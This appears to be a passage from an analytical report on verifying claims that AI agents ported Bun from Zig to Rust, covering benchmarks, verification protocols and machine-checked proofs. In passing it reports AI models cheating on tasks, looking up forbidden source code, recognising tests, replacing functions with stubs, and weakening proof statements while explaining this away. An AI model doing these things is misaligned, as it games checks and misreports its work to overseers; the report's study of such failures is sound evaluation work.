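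Other evidence is more anecdotal. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the results for its Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit", because the team used different models for different benchmarks. It also reports that OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, and kept this secret until it announced its o3 model's high score on the benchmark. According to Cummins-Mburu and colleagues, Google reported 71.8% for a Gemini model on a general knowledge exam, but outside researchers got 65.2%.

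Some researchers have looked for selective reporting and not found it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared estimates of models' ability from benchmarks on which a leading lab had published a score with estimates from benchmarks on which none had. If labs were tuning their models for the published benchmarks or hiding bad scores, the models should look better on those benchmarks. The difference was not statistically significant. This is some evidence against large-scale gaming, but the test is coarse because a benchmark counts as published for every lab once one lab has reported a score on it.

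*The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (2026) examined cost reporting in 1,122 published results where AI replaced another scientific method. Papers in which the AI did better were no more or less likely to give a numerical computing cost than papers in which it did not (p = 0.81). That is reassuring about one kind of bias, but it can't show whether researchers leave out costs when they are high, because the missing figures are unknown. Scientists writing papers also have different incentives from companies selling models.

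Selective reporting clearly happens among AI developers, though its average effect may be smaller than the worst cases suggest. It probably affects software announcements more than benchmarks, because other people can usually rerun a benchmark and will notice if a developer leaves out its score on a well-known one. If an AI fails to build a web browser and the developer never mentions the attempt, outsiders won't notice that anything is missing.

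One remedy is to announce the test before knowing the result. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) recommends that AI developers publish in advance which safety test results would indicate a substantial increase in risk, while remaining free to revise their interpretation later. A company starting a port could likewise publish its tests, budget and deadline on the first day.

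### The critics' interests

Critics have motives too. Kelley leads Zig, the language that Bun abandoned. Bun had been donating $60,000 a year to the Zig Software Foundation, but stopped after the acquisition. Many people regarded Bun as the best-known program written in Zig, so its bugs reflected on the language. Kelley has a reason to blame those bugs on Bun's programmers, just as Sumner has a reason to say that a new language was the solution.

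Kelley would probably have found fault with the port whether it was good or bad, so the fact that he criticised it has a likelihood ratio near 1, as does Anthropic's publicity. Readers have to check each of his objections separately. He was right that much of the reduction in size had nothing to do with Rust, but wrong that the Bun team had ignored link-time optimisation.

Kelley's admission that Sumner had completed the port is different, because a hostile expert is much less likely to admit a success that didn't happen. Suppose Kelley would admit success half the time if the port worked and 5% of the time if it didn't. His admission is then 10 times as likely if the port worked, which is enough to raise a reader's confidence that it did from 50% to 91%. A colleague of Sumner's might praise the port 95% of the time if it worked and 70% of the time if it didn't. That praise is only about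 1.4 times as likely if the port worked, so it would raise the same reader's confidence only to 58%.

The 5% may be too low. Kelley writes that he and his colleagues had come to see Bun as a liability and were "ecstatic" about the rewrite because it freed them of Bun. A successful port suited him in that respect, but it also contradicted his belief that the technology wasn't ready and his low opinion of Bun's engineering. His admission is therefore still stronger evidence than a supporter's praise. He doesn't report testing the Rust version himself, so his contribution is an expert's judgement of the public evidence, in which he had strong reason to look for signs of failure.

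Admissions by Anthropic's staff deserve extra weight for the same reason, though some do little to weaken the announcement. Sumner's list of 19 regressions does him little harm, because he can add that the team has fixed them all, and a few confessed mistakes make the rest of a post more believable. His statement that the team would never have done the rewrite by hand deserves more weight, since it weakens his own claim of a saving. So does Carlini's admission that Claude "simply cheats" when compiling part of Linux, because it limits the main achievement he was announcing.

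michaellady made a costly admission from the critics' side. He had accused the Bun team of ignoring its own audit's main recommendation for preventing errors with exclusive references. He then found the change in the code, put a correction near the top of his analysis and rewrote his conclusion. His remaining criticisms are more credible for it.

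## What do controlled tests say AI can build unaided?

In November 2026, Anthropic wrote in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that the two models had helped its engineers "complete otherwise-infeasible software migrations". Hardly anyone outside the company can check this claim. Readers can still consider how plausible it was before they read it, which affects how much any later check should convince them.

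Benchmarks are a good source for that starting point. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and scoring rules. Its makers choose the tasks before they know the results, run each model on all of them without human help, often several times, and count the failures. An announcement, by contrast, usually describes one project that someone chose to publicise after it had succeeded, and a person often steered the agents. Benchmarks therefore give a much better idea of how often AI succeeds, although their tasks may be unlike the project in the announcement.

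### MirrorCode

MirrorCode is the benchmark most like the announced projects. The research group Epoch AI developed it with METR, which measures how well AI systems do complex tasks on their own. METR also funded the work (Rein, 2026, *MirrorCode*). The two groups published preliminary results in April 2026 and the full benchmark in June.

Each task is to rebuild one of 25 existing programs, which range from small Unix utilities to interpreters for programming languages. All are command-line programs, which people run by typing commands and which mostly print text in response. Epoch AI gives the model the documentation, some example tests and a copy of the original that it can run but not read. The model has no source code or internet access. It can check how the original handles a badly formed date, for example, by typing one in. It can also score its own version on the example tests any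 number of times.

On average, 34% of the tests in the final score are held out, so a program can't pass by looking up the expected answer to each example. A program's output must match the original's exactly, including error messages. A task counts as solved only if every test passes. Scoring takes place in a separate environment without the original, so a program that secretly calls the original will fail. Epoch AI also instructed agents to try to cheat, and none succeeded.

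The best-known result in Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* is for gotree, a set of tools for working with evolutionary trees. The original has over 40 commands and about 16,000 lines of Go code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks, which would cost roughly $6,300 to $54,000 at a salary of $165,000 a year. The low end is 25 times what the model cost, but there is no report of an engineer doing the job.

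Strictly speaking, the model failed, because its best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and got one unusual case wrong in a command for editing dates. In a footnote, Epoch AI calls this near-perfect, which seems fair.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that Opus 4.7 had a solve rate of 56%, the highest of any model. GPT-5.5 reached 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 32%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days on a single MirrorCode task*. Clark, in *Import AI 466*, quotes the researchers' estimate that the best models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%. He also quotes their finding that, across all models, 17 of the 25 programs had at least one perfect run and another four had a run that passed over 99% of the tests.

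Those totals suggest that success depends more on the program than on luck. If each attempt had an independent 56% chance of success, three attempts at each program would solve 91% of them. The researchers tried several models and programming languages, so most programs had more than three attempts, yet eight never had a perfect run. So the fact that AI rebuilt one program doesn't necessarily mean it could rebuild a different one by trying again.

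A program's size is also an unreliable guide to its difficulty. Models struggled most with ruff, which checks and formats Python code, and did badly on a mathematics package and a library that authenticates email. But Opus 4.7 rebuilt pkl, a configuration language from Apple with 61,000 lines of code. The Decoder reported that no model solved any of the large tasks, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's pkl example unless pkl falls in a smaller size category. Line counts themselves can be misleading. Clark lists a program that selects and reorders table columns at 87,000 lines, presumably because the count includes the larger toolkit it belongs to.

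One attempt at one of the largest programs ran for 19 days without human help and cost $2,600. This shows that a model can keep working for weeks, but not that the result was correct. Many coding benchmarks would have stopped such a run early because, according to Epoch AI, they limit spending to between $1 and $10 per task. A $10 limit would also have stopped the gotree run at about 4% of its eventual cost.

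The 56% is now out of date. Epoch AI's current leaderboard omits the small programs and tests the other 15 in two languages, usually Go and the much rarer Ada. Each model gets three attempts at each task, with up to seven days and 10 billion tokens per attempt. Most attempts in the original study had 1 billion tokens and no time limit. Scores under the new rules can't be compared with the 56%, and the 19-day run would exceed the new time limit. Stronger models have also appeared since June. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee put Fable 5.1 at 167 and GPT-6 Astra at 164 on Epoch AI's combined index of software engineering benchmarks, and both models already have successors. Epoch AI still describes MirrorCode as not fully solved.

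METR is best known for estimating how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model fails half the time, and it needed more long tasks to do this. One of its researchers has said that MirrorCode turned out to be less representative of METR's existing tasks than hoped, and that models seem to have partly saturated it while it was still in development. The first point matters more for judging announcements, because a model that can do 17 weeks' worth of rebuilding can't necessarily do 17 weeks' worth of other programming.

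A reader of Epoch AI's newsletter argued in a comment that most of the programs are collections of standard functions with little architecture, so a model can complete them in small pieces that resemble its training data. This is plausible for gotree, which has about 40 commands, but less convincing for pkl, because the parts of a language have to work together.

### ProgramBench

A second benchmark, *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), seems to contradict the first. Its models also had to rebuild programs from documentation and a copy they could run but not read. The 200 programs had a median length of 8,635 lines, and the hardest included the video converter FFmpeg, the database SQLite and the interpreter for the PHP language.

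None of the nine tested models solved a single program. Opus 4.7 did best, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs. The paper is dated 6 May, and on 12 May Lieret (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had become the first model to solve a task. It did so at two settings that allow more reasoning, choosing C at one and Python at the other.

| | MirrorCode, June 2026 | ProgramBench, May 2026 |
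|---|---|---|
| Programs | 25 | 200 |
| Tests the model can see | About two thirds | None |
| Limit on each attempt | Usually 1 billion tokens; no time limit | 6 hours and 1,000 steps |
| Cost with Opus 4.7 | $251 for gotree | $3.81 per program on average |
| Solved | Every test passes | Every test passes |
| Near miss | Over 99% of tests | At least 95% of tests |
| Opus 4.7's score | 56% | 0% solved, 3% near misses |

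Some of the contrast comes from how people report partial success. Epoch AI describes gotree as a program that AI can rebuild, whereas the same result would count as a failure in ProgramBench's main score. Requiring every test to pass is very demanding when there are hundreds of them. ProgramBench has a median of 770 tests per program. If a rebuilt program had an independent 99% chance of passing each one, its chance of passing all 770 would be

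0.99⁷⁷⁰ ≈ 0.04%.

At 99.9% per test, the chance of passing every test would be 46%. These figures are only illustrations, because one mistake can break many tests and so real failures tend to cluster. But they show how a model could go from solving almost no programs to solving nearly half by making slightly fewer mistakes. A model can therefore score 0% even if its programs mostly work.

Scoring can't explain the whole difference, though. Opus 4.7 had a near miss on only 3% of ProgramBench's programs but solved 56% of MirrorCode's outright. The programs differ, but so does the models' effort. On ProgramBench, models submitted their work before reaching any limit in 98.1% of runs, and GPT-5.4 typically stopped after 17 commands. Yang and colleagues conclude that the limits did not hold the models back, which is probably true, but their models had no tests to show that the work was unfinished.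 MirrorCode's models could see how many example tests still failed, which gave them a reason to continue. CodeMeepo's developers also saw a single agent stop before its port compiled.

The two sets of tasks may also differ in fairness. An AI agent wrote ProgramBench's tests with access to the original source code, which the model rebuilding the program could not read. Yang and colleagues reply that the model can discover any behaviour in the tests by running the original program. They also checked all 200 tasks and found no test that used an option missing from the documentation. A perfect score is therefore possible in principle, but the model still has to choose the right inputs, and a program as complicated as FFmpeg accepts far too many to try them all.

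Vetto, a company that builds such tasks, audited ProgramBench and released 50 tasks of its own with the same design. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* says the documentation gives only part of the specification, and adds checks for duplicate tests, faulty environments and unfair tasks. Vetto has a commercial interest in finding faults in the original, but its criticism and the difference in effort both suggest that ProgramBench's first scores understate what models can do with enough money, time and feedback.

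Both benchmarks compare a program's output but not its speed or memory use, so Carlini's compiler would have lost no points for producing slow code. In ProgramBench, the rebuilt programs that passed at least 75% of their tests had a median length of 1,173 lines, compared with 3,068 for the originals. Some of the missing lines probably belong to missing features, but a model working alone often needs less code than people used. The million lines in some announcements are therefore weak evidence of how much the software does.

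### Scores that mislead

Benchmarks have also turned out to be flawed. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing problems in existing software, in August 2024, and AI companies routinely quoted scores on it when they launched models. OpenAI dropped the benchmark in February 2026, citing flawed tests and leaks of the tasks into training data in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026). In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that every published leaderboard come with an audit trail that includes audit results, checks for leaks, any requirements that the tests assume without stating them, and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks.

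Models can also cheat by looking up the answers. When Yang and colleagues gave four models internet access but forbade cheating, a panel of nine AI judges flagged the three stronger models on 20% to 36% of tasks, mostly for looking up the original source code. The judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of those models' tasks, so the true rates are uncertain. The researchers' main results come from runs without internet access.

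An agent without internet access may still look for an existing solution. Snorkel AI (2026), which runs its own benchmark, found signs in 49% of trials that Fable 5 knew it was being tested, compared with 16.7% for Claude Opus 4.8. These signs tended to appear when an agent was looking for an existing solution. Epoch AI's separate scoring environment and hidden tests are useful partly because they don't depend on the model's honesty.

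A benchmark score can fail to measure the model it is listed under. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5's safeguards sometimes made it refuse test questions or pass them to the older Opus 4.8. On ProgramBench, this happened 100% of the time. A ProgramBench score listed under Fable 5 would therefore understate the ability of the model that did much of the work on Bun.

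### Could the models have remembered the programs?

MirrorCode's targets are open-source programs, so a model may have been trained on their source code. If it rebuilt gotree largely from memory, the result would be weak evidence that it could rebuild a program it had never seen.

Epoch AI screened the programs for signs that models had memorised them. Models rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed to rebuild some that did. If memorisation were the main reason for success, one would expect the reverse. Epoch AI concludes that memorisation did not dominate the results but may have contributed, and expects the abilities it measured to carry over to unfamiliar code.

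Any such screen can miss memorization, because a model might remember how a program works without remembering its text. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) point out that two pieces of code can do the same thing while looking quite different. They compare a version of Olmo-3-32B that was trained on certain code with an earlier version that was not. This is a much better test than searching for copied text, but it requires both versions of the model, and outsiders can't obtain a copy of Claude that has never seen gotree.

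Changing the programming language is an easier test to run, since a model can't copy Go code into a program that must be written in Ada. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both rebuilt gotree in several languages. Yang and colleagues applied the same idea to ProgramBench by forbidding the original program's language. Scores fell noticeably for Opus 4.7 and 4.6, rose by 4.2% for each of the three GPT models, and barely changed for the rest. Memory may have helped the two Claude models when the original language was allowed, but they may also write some languages better than others. Changing the language doesn't completely rule out memory, since a model could remember a program's design and express it in a new language.

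Testing on private code avoids the problem. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tested models on code that was licensed from companies and isn't on the public internet. The best result was 38.8%, by Fable 5.1 in Claude Code. This result isn't directly comparable with MirrorCode's, because Real-SWE had only ten tasks, and they involved changing existing business software, such as billing and tax calculations, rather than rebuilding a program. But a company that wants similar work done on its own private software should probably expect results closer to Real-SWE's than to MirrorCode's.

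Memorisation is a much smaller worry for the Bun port, because the agents had the Zig code to work from and there was no Rust version of Bun to memorise. It is a bigger worry for programs built from scratch, as critics of Carlini's compiler pointed out.

### From rebuilt programs to Bun

Bun's Zig code was about 33 times as long as gotree and nine times as long as pkl. Bun also does things that MirrorCode hardly tests, such as serving many web requests at once and sharing memory with a JavaScript engine. If Sumner had claimed that one model rebuilt Bun unaided from its documentation, the benchmarks would have been a good reason to doubt him.

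He claimed success at an easier task, in which his agents could read the source code and run a huge test suite, and an expert corrected their instructions when they went wrong. Epoch AI says that rebuilding a program without its source means working out a structure for the whole program, "rather than merely translating the code piece-by-piece". A close port is mostly such a translation, so Bun's size mainly meant more files to translate, although the agents still had to make the pieces fit together.

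The gotree result also provides a rough check on the cost of the Bun port. The gotree run with Opus 4.7 cost about 1.6 cents per line of the original program. At that rate, porting Bun would have cost about $8,400, but the tokens cost about $165,000, or 31 cents a line. A higher rate is unsurprising because Bun is a harder program, Sumner's model cost more per token, and half of his agents were reviewers for much of the project. The comparison can't confirm the $165,000 figure, but the figure isn't suspiciously low for the work he described.

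Together, these results make it quite plausible that AI could complete the Bun port, even to someone who distrusts Anthropic. They give much less support to the claim that the port was free of mistakes. According to The Decoder, even failed attempts at MirrorCode usually pass 90% or more of the tests, so a program that mostly works but fails in some unusual cases is an ordinary result. Bun's 19 known regressions fit this pattern, though its team had far more help finding and fixing faults than a model gets in a benchmark.

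The same evidence can count against an announcement, as it does with Cursor's browser. Truell said in January that his company had built a browser with GPT-5.2. In May, the newer GPT-5.4 solved none of ProgramBench's 200 programs, and the largest were far beyond every model tested. This makes a partly working browser more likely than a complete one, and Willison found a partly working one when he ran it. The test results don't prove that Cursor couldn't have built a complete browser, because it had many more agents and a much larger budget.

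### Why an original to copy helps

An agent porting a program can check its version against the original thousands of times without asking anyone. A model that is often wrong can therefore still get the port right if it keeps trying and the checks are good. People find this work tedious, which is one reason so many old programs are never rewritten.

Vetto recommends such tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for good results, because hundreds of automatic checks can measure the model's progress. If AI companies train on similar tasks, models may be better at them than at other programming.

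Much other work has no original to compare with. An engineer designing a new product has to find out what customers want, and no test can show whether she has chosen the right features. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six leading models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of its employees. One of the six was Fable 5.2, which Anthropic credits with helping to complete the infeasible migrations. Both reports can be true because a migration comes with a working program to copy.

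## What would independent verification require?

Critical software, such as aircraft controls, had to pass outside checks long before AI wrote any of it. The engineering association IEEE sets rules for these checks in Standard 1012, last revised in IEEE (2025). The standard distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence. The Malaysian government's *Definition of IV&V* (independent verification and validation) requires all three.

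Reviewers are technically independent if they did not help build the software and work out for themselves what it should do. They are managerially independent if they, not the developer, decide what to examine and when to stop. They are financially independent if the developer does not control their budget. If the fictional company Halden hires a testing firm but lets its own project manager choose which parts of the software the firm may see, the firm is not managerially independent.

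Sion and April adapt these terms to AI agents. A technically independent verifying agent must not share the builder's conversation, reasoning or tests, and it may also be a different model. For managerial independence, the builder's workflow must not control the agent. In place of financial independence, they ask that the agent's goal not depend on the builder's success.

Three groups that checked the Bun port compare as follows:

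| Reviewer | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude instances during the port | Partial: separate contexts, same model | None: Sumner's workflow started, instructed and stopped them | Weak: Bun's owner supplied the tokens, though the instructions were to find faults |
| Prisma, a launch customer | Strong: its own staff and workload | Strong: it chose the tests | Partial: it used its own money, but its product depends on Bun |
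| Willison, an unpaid outsider | Strong | Strong | Strong |

A check can be independent without being thorough. Willison's was the most independent of the three, but he looked only for evidence that Claude Code contained the port. The Claude reviewers were the least independent, but they examined far more code and caught at least one serious memory error. The 11 rounds of security review after the merge also had little independence, because the Bun team ran them with an Anthropic product.

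Some kinds of outside work are also more independent than others. An older edition of the standard, IEEE (2005), has an annex on checking software whose usual development documents are missing. The annex classes running the software and comparing it with the previous system as independent analysis, but reviewing the developer's own tests or interviewing the developers as not totally independent. By that measure, Prisma's leak test was more independent than michaellady's reading of the port's planning files, although his reading revealed more about how the port was made.

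### Does a second instance of the same model help?

Sion and April ran the most direct test of this. They used three small Python services, one for documents and payments, one for room bookings and one for equipment loans, each with ten written requirements. They wrote the first service themselves and had two other companies' models write the rest. A Claude Sonnet 5.5 agent built each service from its specification and wrote its own tests. Other agents, starting afresh, then wrote tests for the same service.

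To evaluate the tests, the researchers used 46 versions of the services, each with one small planted fault that the tests supplied to the builder did not catch. They repeated the whole procedure five times. The table gives the percentage of faults that each set of tests detected.

| Who wrote the tests | What they could see | Documents | Bookings | Loans | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The builder | Specification, supplied tests, its own program | 77.1 | 84.7 | 93.3 | 85.1 |
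| New Claude instance | Specification only | 84.3 | 94.1 | 93.3 | 90.6 |
| New Claude instance | Specification and program | 91.4 | 96.5 | 93.3 | 93.7 |
| New Claude instance | Specification, then program | 92.9 | 100.0 | 93.3 | 95.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | Specification, then program | 72.9 | 91.8 | 90.7 | 85.1 |

The new Claude instance that saw the specification first and the program later missed less than a third as many faults as the builder. One fault involved the labels a payment service uses to recognise repeated requests and avoid charging twice. The labels should belong to a user, but the faulty version tied them to a single login session. The builder had programmed this correctly every time but never tested it. The builder's tests also never caught a similar fault in how the service split long lists into pages. The new instance caught these two faults in 6 of 10 chances.

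Part of the improvement may come from extra work rather than a fresh start. The instances that could see the program also received examples of faults their tests had missed and could add more tests, which the builder could not do. The instance that saw only the specification is better evidence for the effect of a fresh start, because it had less information than the builder but found more faults. It also noticed ambiguities in the specification that the builder never raised.

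GPT-5.5 did no better than the builder's own tests. This shows that a reviewer from another provider is not always an improvement, but it is only weak evidence against using one, because the researchers compared a single pair of models and GPT-5.5 may have been worse at the task.

A larger limitation of the study is that all 15 programs the builder wrote were correct, so the researchers could measure how often reviewers would block a good program, but not how often they would stop a bad one from reaching users. At first, the tests from the best-performing set-up rejected 14 of the 15 correct programs.

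Most of the wrong rejections came from a mistake in the researchers' harness. It ran every test without arguments, so tests designed to run on several sets of values failed on every program. Correcting this reduced wrong rejections across the four reviewing set-ups from 42 out of 60 to 20. One builder had already pointed out the problem and refused to change its program.

These results support Sumner's decision to give reviewers separate contexts, even though they were all instances of Claude. A second instance can notice something that the first forgot to test. But the main worry about such reviewers is that they may misunderstand a requirement the same way the builder does. The study couldn't test this because its builder never misunderstood a requirement. The results also may not apply to Bun, because it is vastly larger than the three services and its reviewers mostly read code changes,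 while the agents in the study wrote tests.

A company can therefore use reviews by its own model as a cheap way to find mistakes. The best set-up used about 126,000 tokens per service, which would cost around $6 even at $50 per million tokens. But the company should not present these reviews as independent verification, because it still chooses the instructions, decides when the reviewers stop and has an interest in the result.

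### A protocol for a claim the size of Bun's

A full check of an announcement like Sumner's would take about ten steps. The table matches each step to the six parts of the claim and roughly estimates the effort.

| Step | Part of the claim | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Freeze and publish the exact code | It exists and works | The company, in an hour |
| 2. Rebuild the program from source | It exists and works | A lone reader, in about an hour if the instructions are good |
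| 3. Run old and new versions on the same generated inputs | It works; it is better | A lone reader for one project; a funded team for wide coverage |
| 4. Write held-out tests from the specification | It works | A funded team, in a few months |
| 5. Audit the unsafe code | It is better | A funded team, in a week for a sample |
| 6. Release prompts, logs and a list of interventions | The AI did it; people did little | The company |
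| 7. Account for all costs | It took the stated time and money | The company, with an outside accountant |
| 8. Repeat the run with the public model | The AI did it; others could do the same | A funded team |
| 9. Report failed attempts | Others could do the same; the cost | The company |
| 10. Return after 6 and 12 months | It works; it is better | A lone reader for the basics |

Freezing the code prevents arguments about which version someone tested. Critics of Cursor's browser tried commits that would not compile, and Cursor then pointed to a newer one that did. Git, which stores Bun's history, makes this easy because it computes each commit's identifier from its contents, so changing the code changes the identifier. The company should also publish the compiler version and build settings, because both can change the program's speed.

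Rebuilding shows that the public code produces a working program. Ideally, the result would match the company's release byte for byte, which would also show that the company had not added anything.

In an hour, a reader comfortable with the command line could find the merge commit, install Bun 1.3.14 and a current release, and run one of their own projects on both. This is the most useful check for most people considering the new version, though it provides little evidence about how well that version runs anyone else's software.

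### Comparing the old and new versions

A team could use the Zig version of Bun as an oracle for the Rust version as follows:

1. Build the last Zig version and the merged Rust version with equivalent settings.
2. Generate a large number of inputs, such as short JavaScript programs, damaged configuration files and web requests, and add real open-source projects.
3. Run the old version twice on each input. Ignore anything that differs between the two runs, such as the time of day, because the port can't have caused it.
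4. Run the new version and compare its output, error messages, exit codes and files with those of the old version. Record speed and memory use too.
5. Group the remaining differences by cause and decide which ones are mistakes in the port.

Comparing two versions of the software catches mistakes that automated tools usually miss. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that logic bugs, where software breaks an unstated rule about how it should behave, rarely cause failures that such tools can detect. An error like "oxfmtr" shows up as a difference between the two versions.

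The last step takes the most judgement, because a difference in behaviour between the two versions doesn't show which one is wrong. Dasu and colleagues met this problem when they translated small C programs into Rust. In a program from Meta that distributes network traffic, someone had typed `=`, which changes a value, instead of `==`, which compares two values. Rust rejects the direct translation of that line, so a sensible port behaves differently from the original. Forcing the two to match would restore the bug, but accepting every difference would let translation mistakes through.

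Dasu and colleagues therefore had a model classify each difference as an error in the translation or in the original C. For translation errors, their system sent the Rust back for repair. For errors attributed to the C, it stopped and reported a possible bug instead of accepting the model's classification. They found nine bugs in the original programs this way, and the programs' developers have fixed eight.

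The differences can be few enough to examine. In October, Anthropic compared a new interpreter for part of the Python language with the standard one on more than 1.7 million random programs. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that 99.95% of the results matched. That leaves about 850 programs to examine, and the differences were known unusual cases. Bun would probably produce many more differences, because it also handles files, networks and packages.

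The 2005 edition of IEEE's standard describes this kind of comparison as inexpensive but best suited to smaller functions, and warns that both versions may share an old error. Bun's list of long filenames had such an error. The port also set a lower maximum for that list than the original did, which a comparison would have missed unless one of the inputs exceeded the new maximum.

### Held-out tests and unsafe code

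Held-out tests can find the errors that both versions share, because their writers work from documentation and web standards instead of from either program. The writers should finish the tests before looking at the Rust code and should not show them to the Bun team. Sion and April recommend giving builders only an example of each failure, not the test that found it, so that the tests remain useful for later versions. A team could then use the tests to measure the port's evaluation gap.

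The testers should first run their tests on the Zig version. A test that fails on both versions may be wrong, or it may have found an old bug, but it is not evidence against the port. Running the tests on the Zig version first would also expose a broken harness, like the one in Sion and April's study, before anyone blamed the port for failures the harness caused.

The same researchers propose that a person approve a list of what the tests must show before the agents write any code. The final report would then mark each item as verified, partly verified, violated or not verified. For Bun, one item might be that the new version installs the same packages as the old one from the same configuration file. Because the list shows which items went untested, it is harder to present in a flattering way than a single pass rate.

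An audit of the unsafe code would test Sumner's main reason for moving to Rust. Reading all 13,365 unsafe blocks at five minutes each would take one person about 1,100 hours, or 28 working weeks. A random sample of 300 would take 25 hours. If none of the 300 were faulty, the auditor could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the blocks were faulty, but that could still mean more than 130 of them.

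The auditor would also have to read the code around each block, because a function that looks safe can misuse the unsafe code inside it. Some of this review can be automated. Dasu and colleagues wrote a checker that rejected translations with unnecessarily broad unsafe blocks, or with direct memory access where a safe alternative existed. A similar checker for Bun would need its own rules, because Bun's calls to C and C++ libraries make many unsafe blocks unavoidable.

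### What money can and can't buy

Outsiders can't reconstruct the prompts, the hours people spent or the private attempts that failed. Monperrus showed with TinyMonOS that a developer can publish a complete transcript, but a company may have good reasons not to, such as passwords in the logs or details of an unreleased model. It could instead let an outside accountant examine its bills and staff records in confidence and publish only the totals. Failed attempts are harder to audit unless the company announces every attempt before it starts.

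Anyone can now buy access to Fable models, so a funded team could repeat the port for about $89,200 in tokens at Fable 5.2's prices. Testing whether other companies could do the same would require engineers who have never worked on Bun. In ACM's terms, they would be testing whether the result is reproducible if they used Sumner's guide and workflow scripts, and whether it is replicable if they wrote their own.

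The Rust version of Bun has been public since May, and newer models may have trained on it, so a successful repeat in 2027 might partly reflect memorized code. The team could avoid this by porting another large program that has no public Rust version. Other companies could learn more about their own prospects from that result, but it would no longer verify Bun's exact cost.

The comparison, the held-out tests, a sample audit and a repeat port might together take one engineer about a year, which would cost $165,000 to $300,000 at the salaries used for the human rewrite. Tokens for the repeat port would bring the total to roughly $250,000 to $390,000, more than Sumner's bill for the port. AI agents could do some of the work and lower the cost, but people would still have to decide what counts as a failure.

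Anthropic is the obvious organisation to pay for the review, but the reviewers would then lose some financial independence. Fixing the fee in advance and giving the reviewers the right to publish whatever they find would help. Companies that depend on Bun could also share the cost. Few announcements deserve this much effort. IEEE's standard sets different requirements for different levels of software integrity, and by the same logic an experimental browser needs much less checking than a program that runs other companies' websites.

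The last step is to check the project again later, which takes little effort but can't be rushed. The first stable release came out on 20 August 2026, so checks at six and twelve months would fall on 20 February and 20 August 2027. By then it should be possible to count new memory faults per release, see whether the number of unsafe blocks has fallen, and find out whether people outside Anthropic understand the code well enough to repair it.

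### Machine-checked proofs

All these tests are limited because they try only some of the possible inputs. A formal proof can cover every input that meets stated conditions. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest recent attempt, a project with the company Theorem on 123 open-source libraries.

Anthropic took the libraries' existing fuzz tests and turned the expected outcome of each into a mathematical statement about the compiled program. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the statement was that the program would exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, for any input under 64 MB. Claude then wrote proofs for 239 of these tests in a language called Rocq, and Rocq's kernel, the small program at its core, checked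 them. The work took a few weeks.

Smith (2026) gives the total length of the proofs in the title, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*. OpenNET puts it at about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or 33 lines of proof per instruction. Nobody will read that much, but verification doesn't require it. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense, because the checker will reject any invalid proof and make the model try again.

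A proof can be stronger evidence than any review by another model. A second instance of Claude may make the same mistake as the first about how a C library behaves, but a proof checker applies fixed rules to each step. The same model can therefore write both the program and the proof without weakening the result. Someone independent still has to check that the statement Claude proved is the one users care about.

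Trying to prove that code is correct is also a good way to find errors in it. OpenNET reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, including one in the widely used library libexpat that let certain inputs cause a write past the end of a block of memory. In such cases the proof applies to the repaired code, not to the version people were running.

Anthropic invited outsiders to check the work, but according to EconoTimes it was publishing only selected materials, including the proofs for programs that needed no changes and the statements it had failed to prove. Publishing the failures is useful because outsiders can learn something from them about how often the method doesn't work.

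### What a proof leaves open

The 239 proofs do not show that the libraries give correct answers. A program that ignored its input and exited immediately would also satisfy the statement they prove. Even if someone proved the same statement for Bun's commands, the port could still print "oxfmtr" instead of "oxfmt".

The proofs also depend on a simplified model of a computer. They cover programs that do one thing at a time on a RISC-V processor, with a fixed amount of memory. OpenNET notes that they leave out problems with threads, libraries that load while the program is running, and faulty hardware. Bun uses many threads, and most of its users have x86 or ARM processors. The processor gap is narrowing. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes a proof that covers the whole run of a Linux program on x86, which he believes is the first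 published.

The Axon compiler shows how a proof based on such a model can miss a mistake. Claude Code wrote the compiler and its proofs in 34 days. Rinard (2026) writes in *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* that he did not read the code the proofs covered. An ordinary test then found that the compiler was storing values in a part of the processor that Apple's operating system reserves for itself. The proof could easily have missed this, because its model described the processor but not the operating system's rules.

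Rinard also had to watch the statements Claude was proving. When a proof became difficult, Claude sometimes weakened the conclusion, added an assumption or left a part unproved, and explained why this was acceptable. Sumner's agents did much the same when they replaced functions with stubs. A checker will accept a weaker statement if its proof is valid, so a person has to compare the final statement with the original goal.

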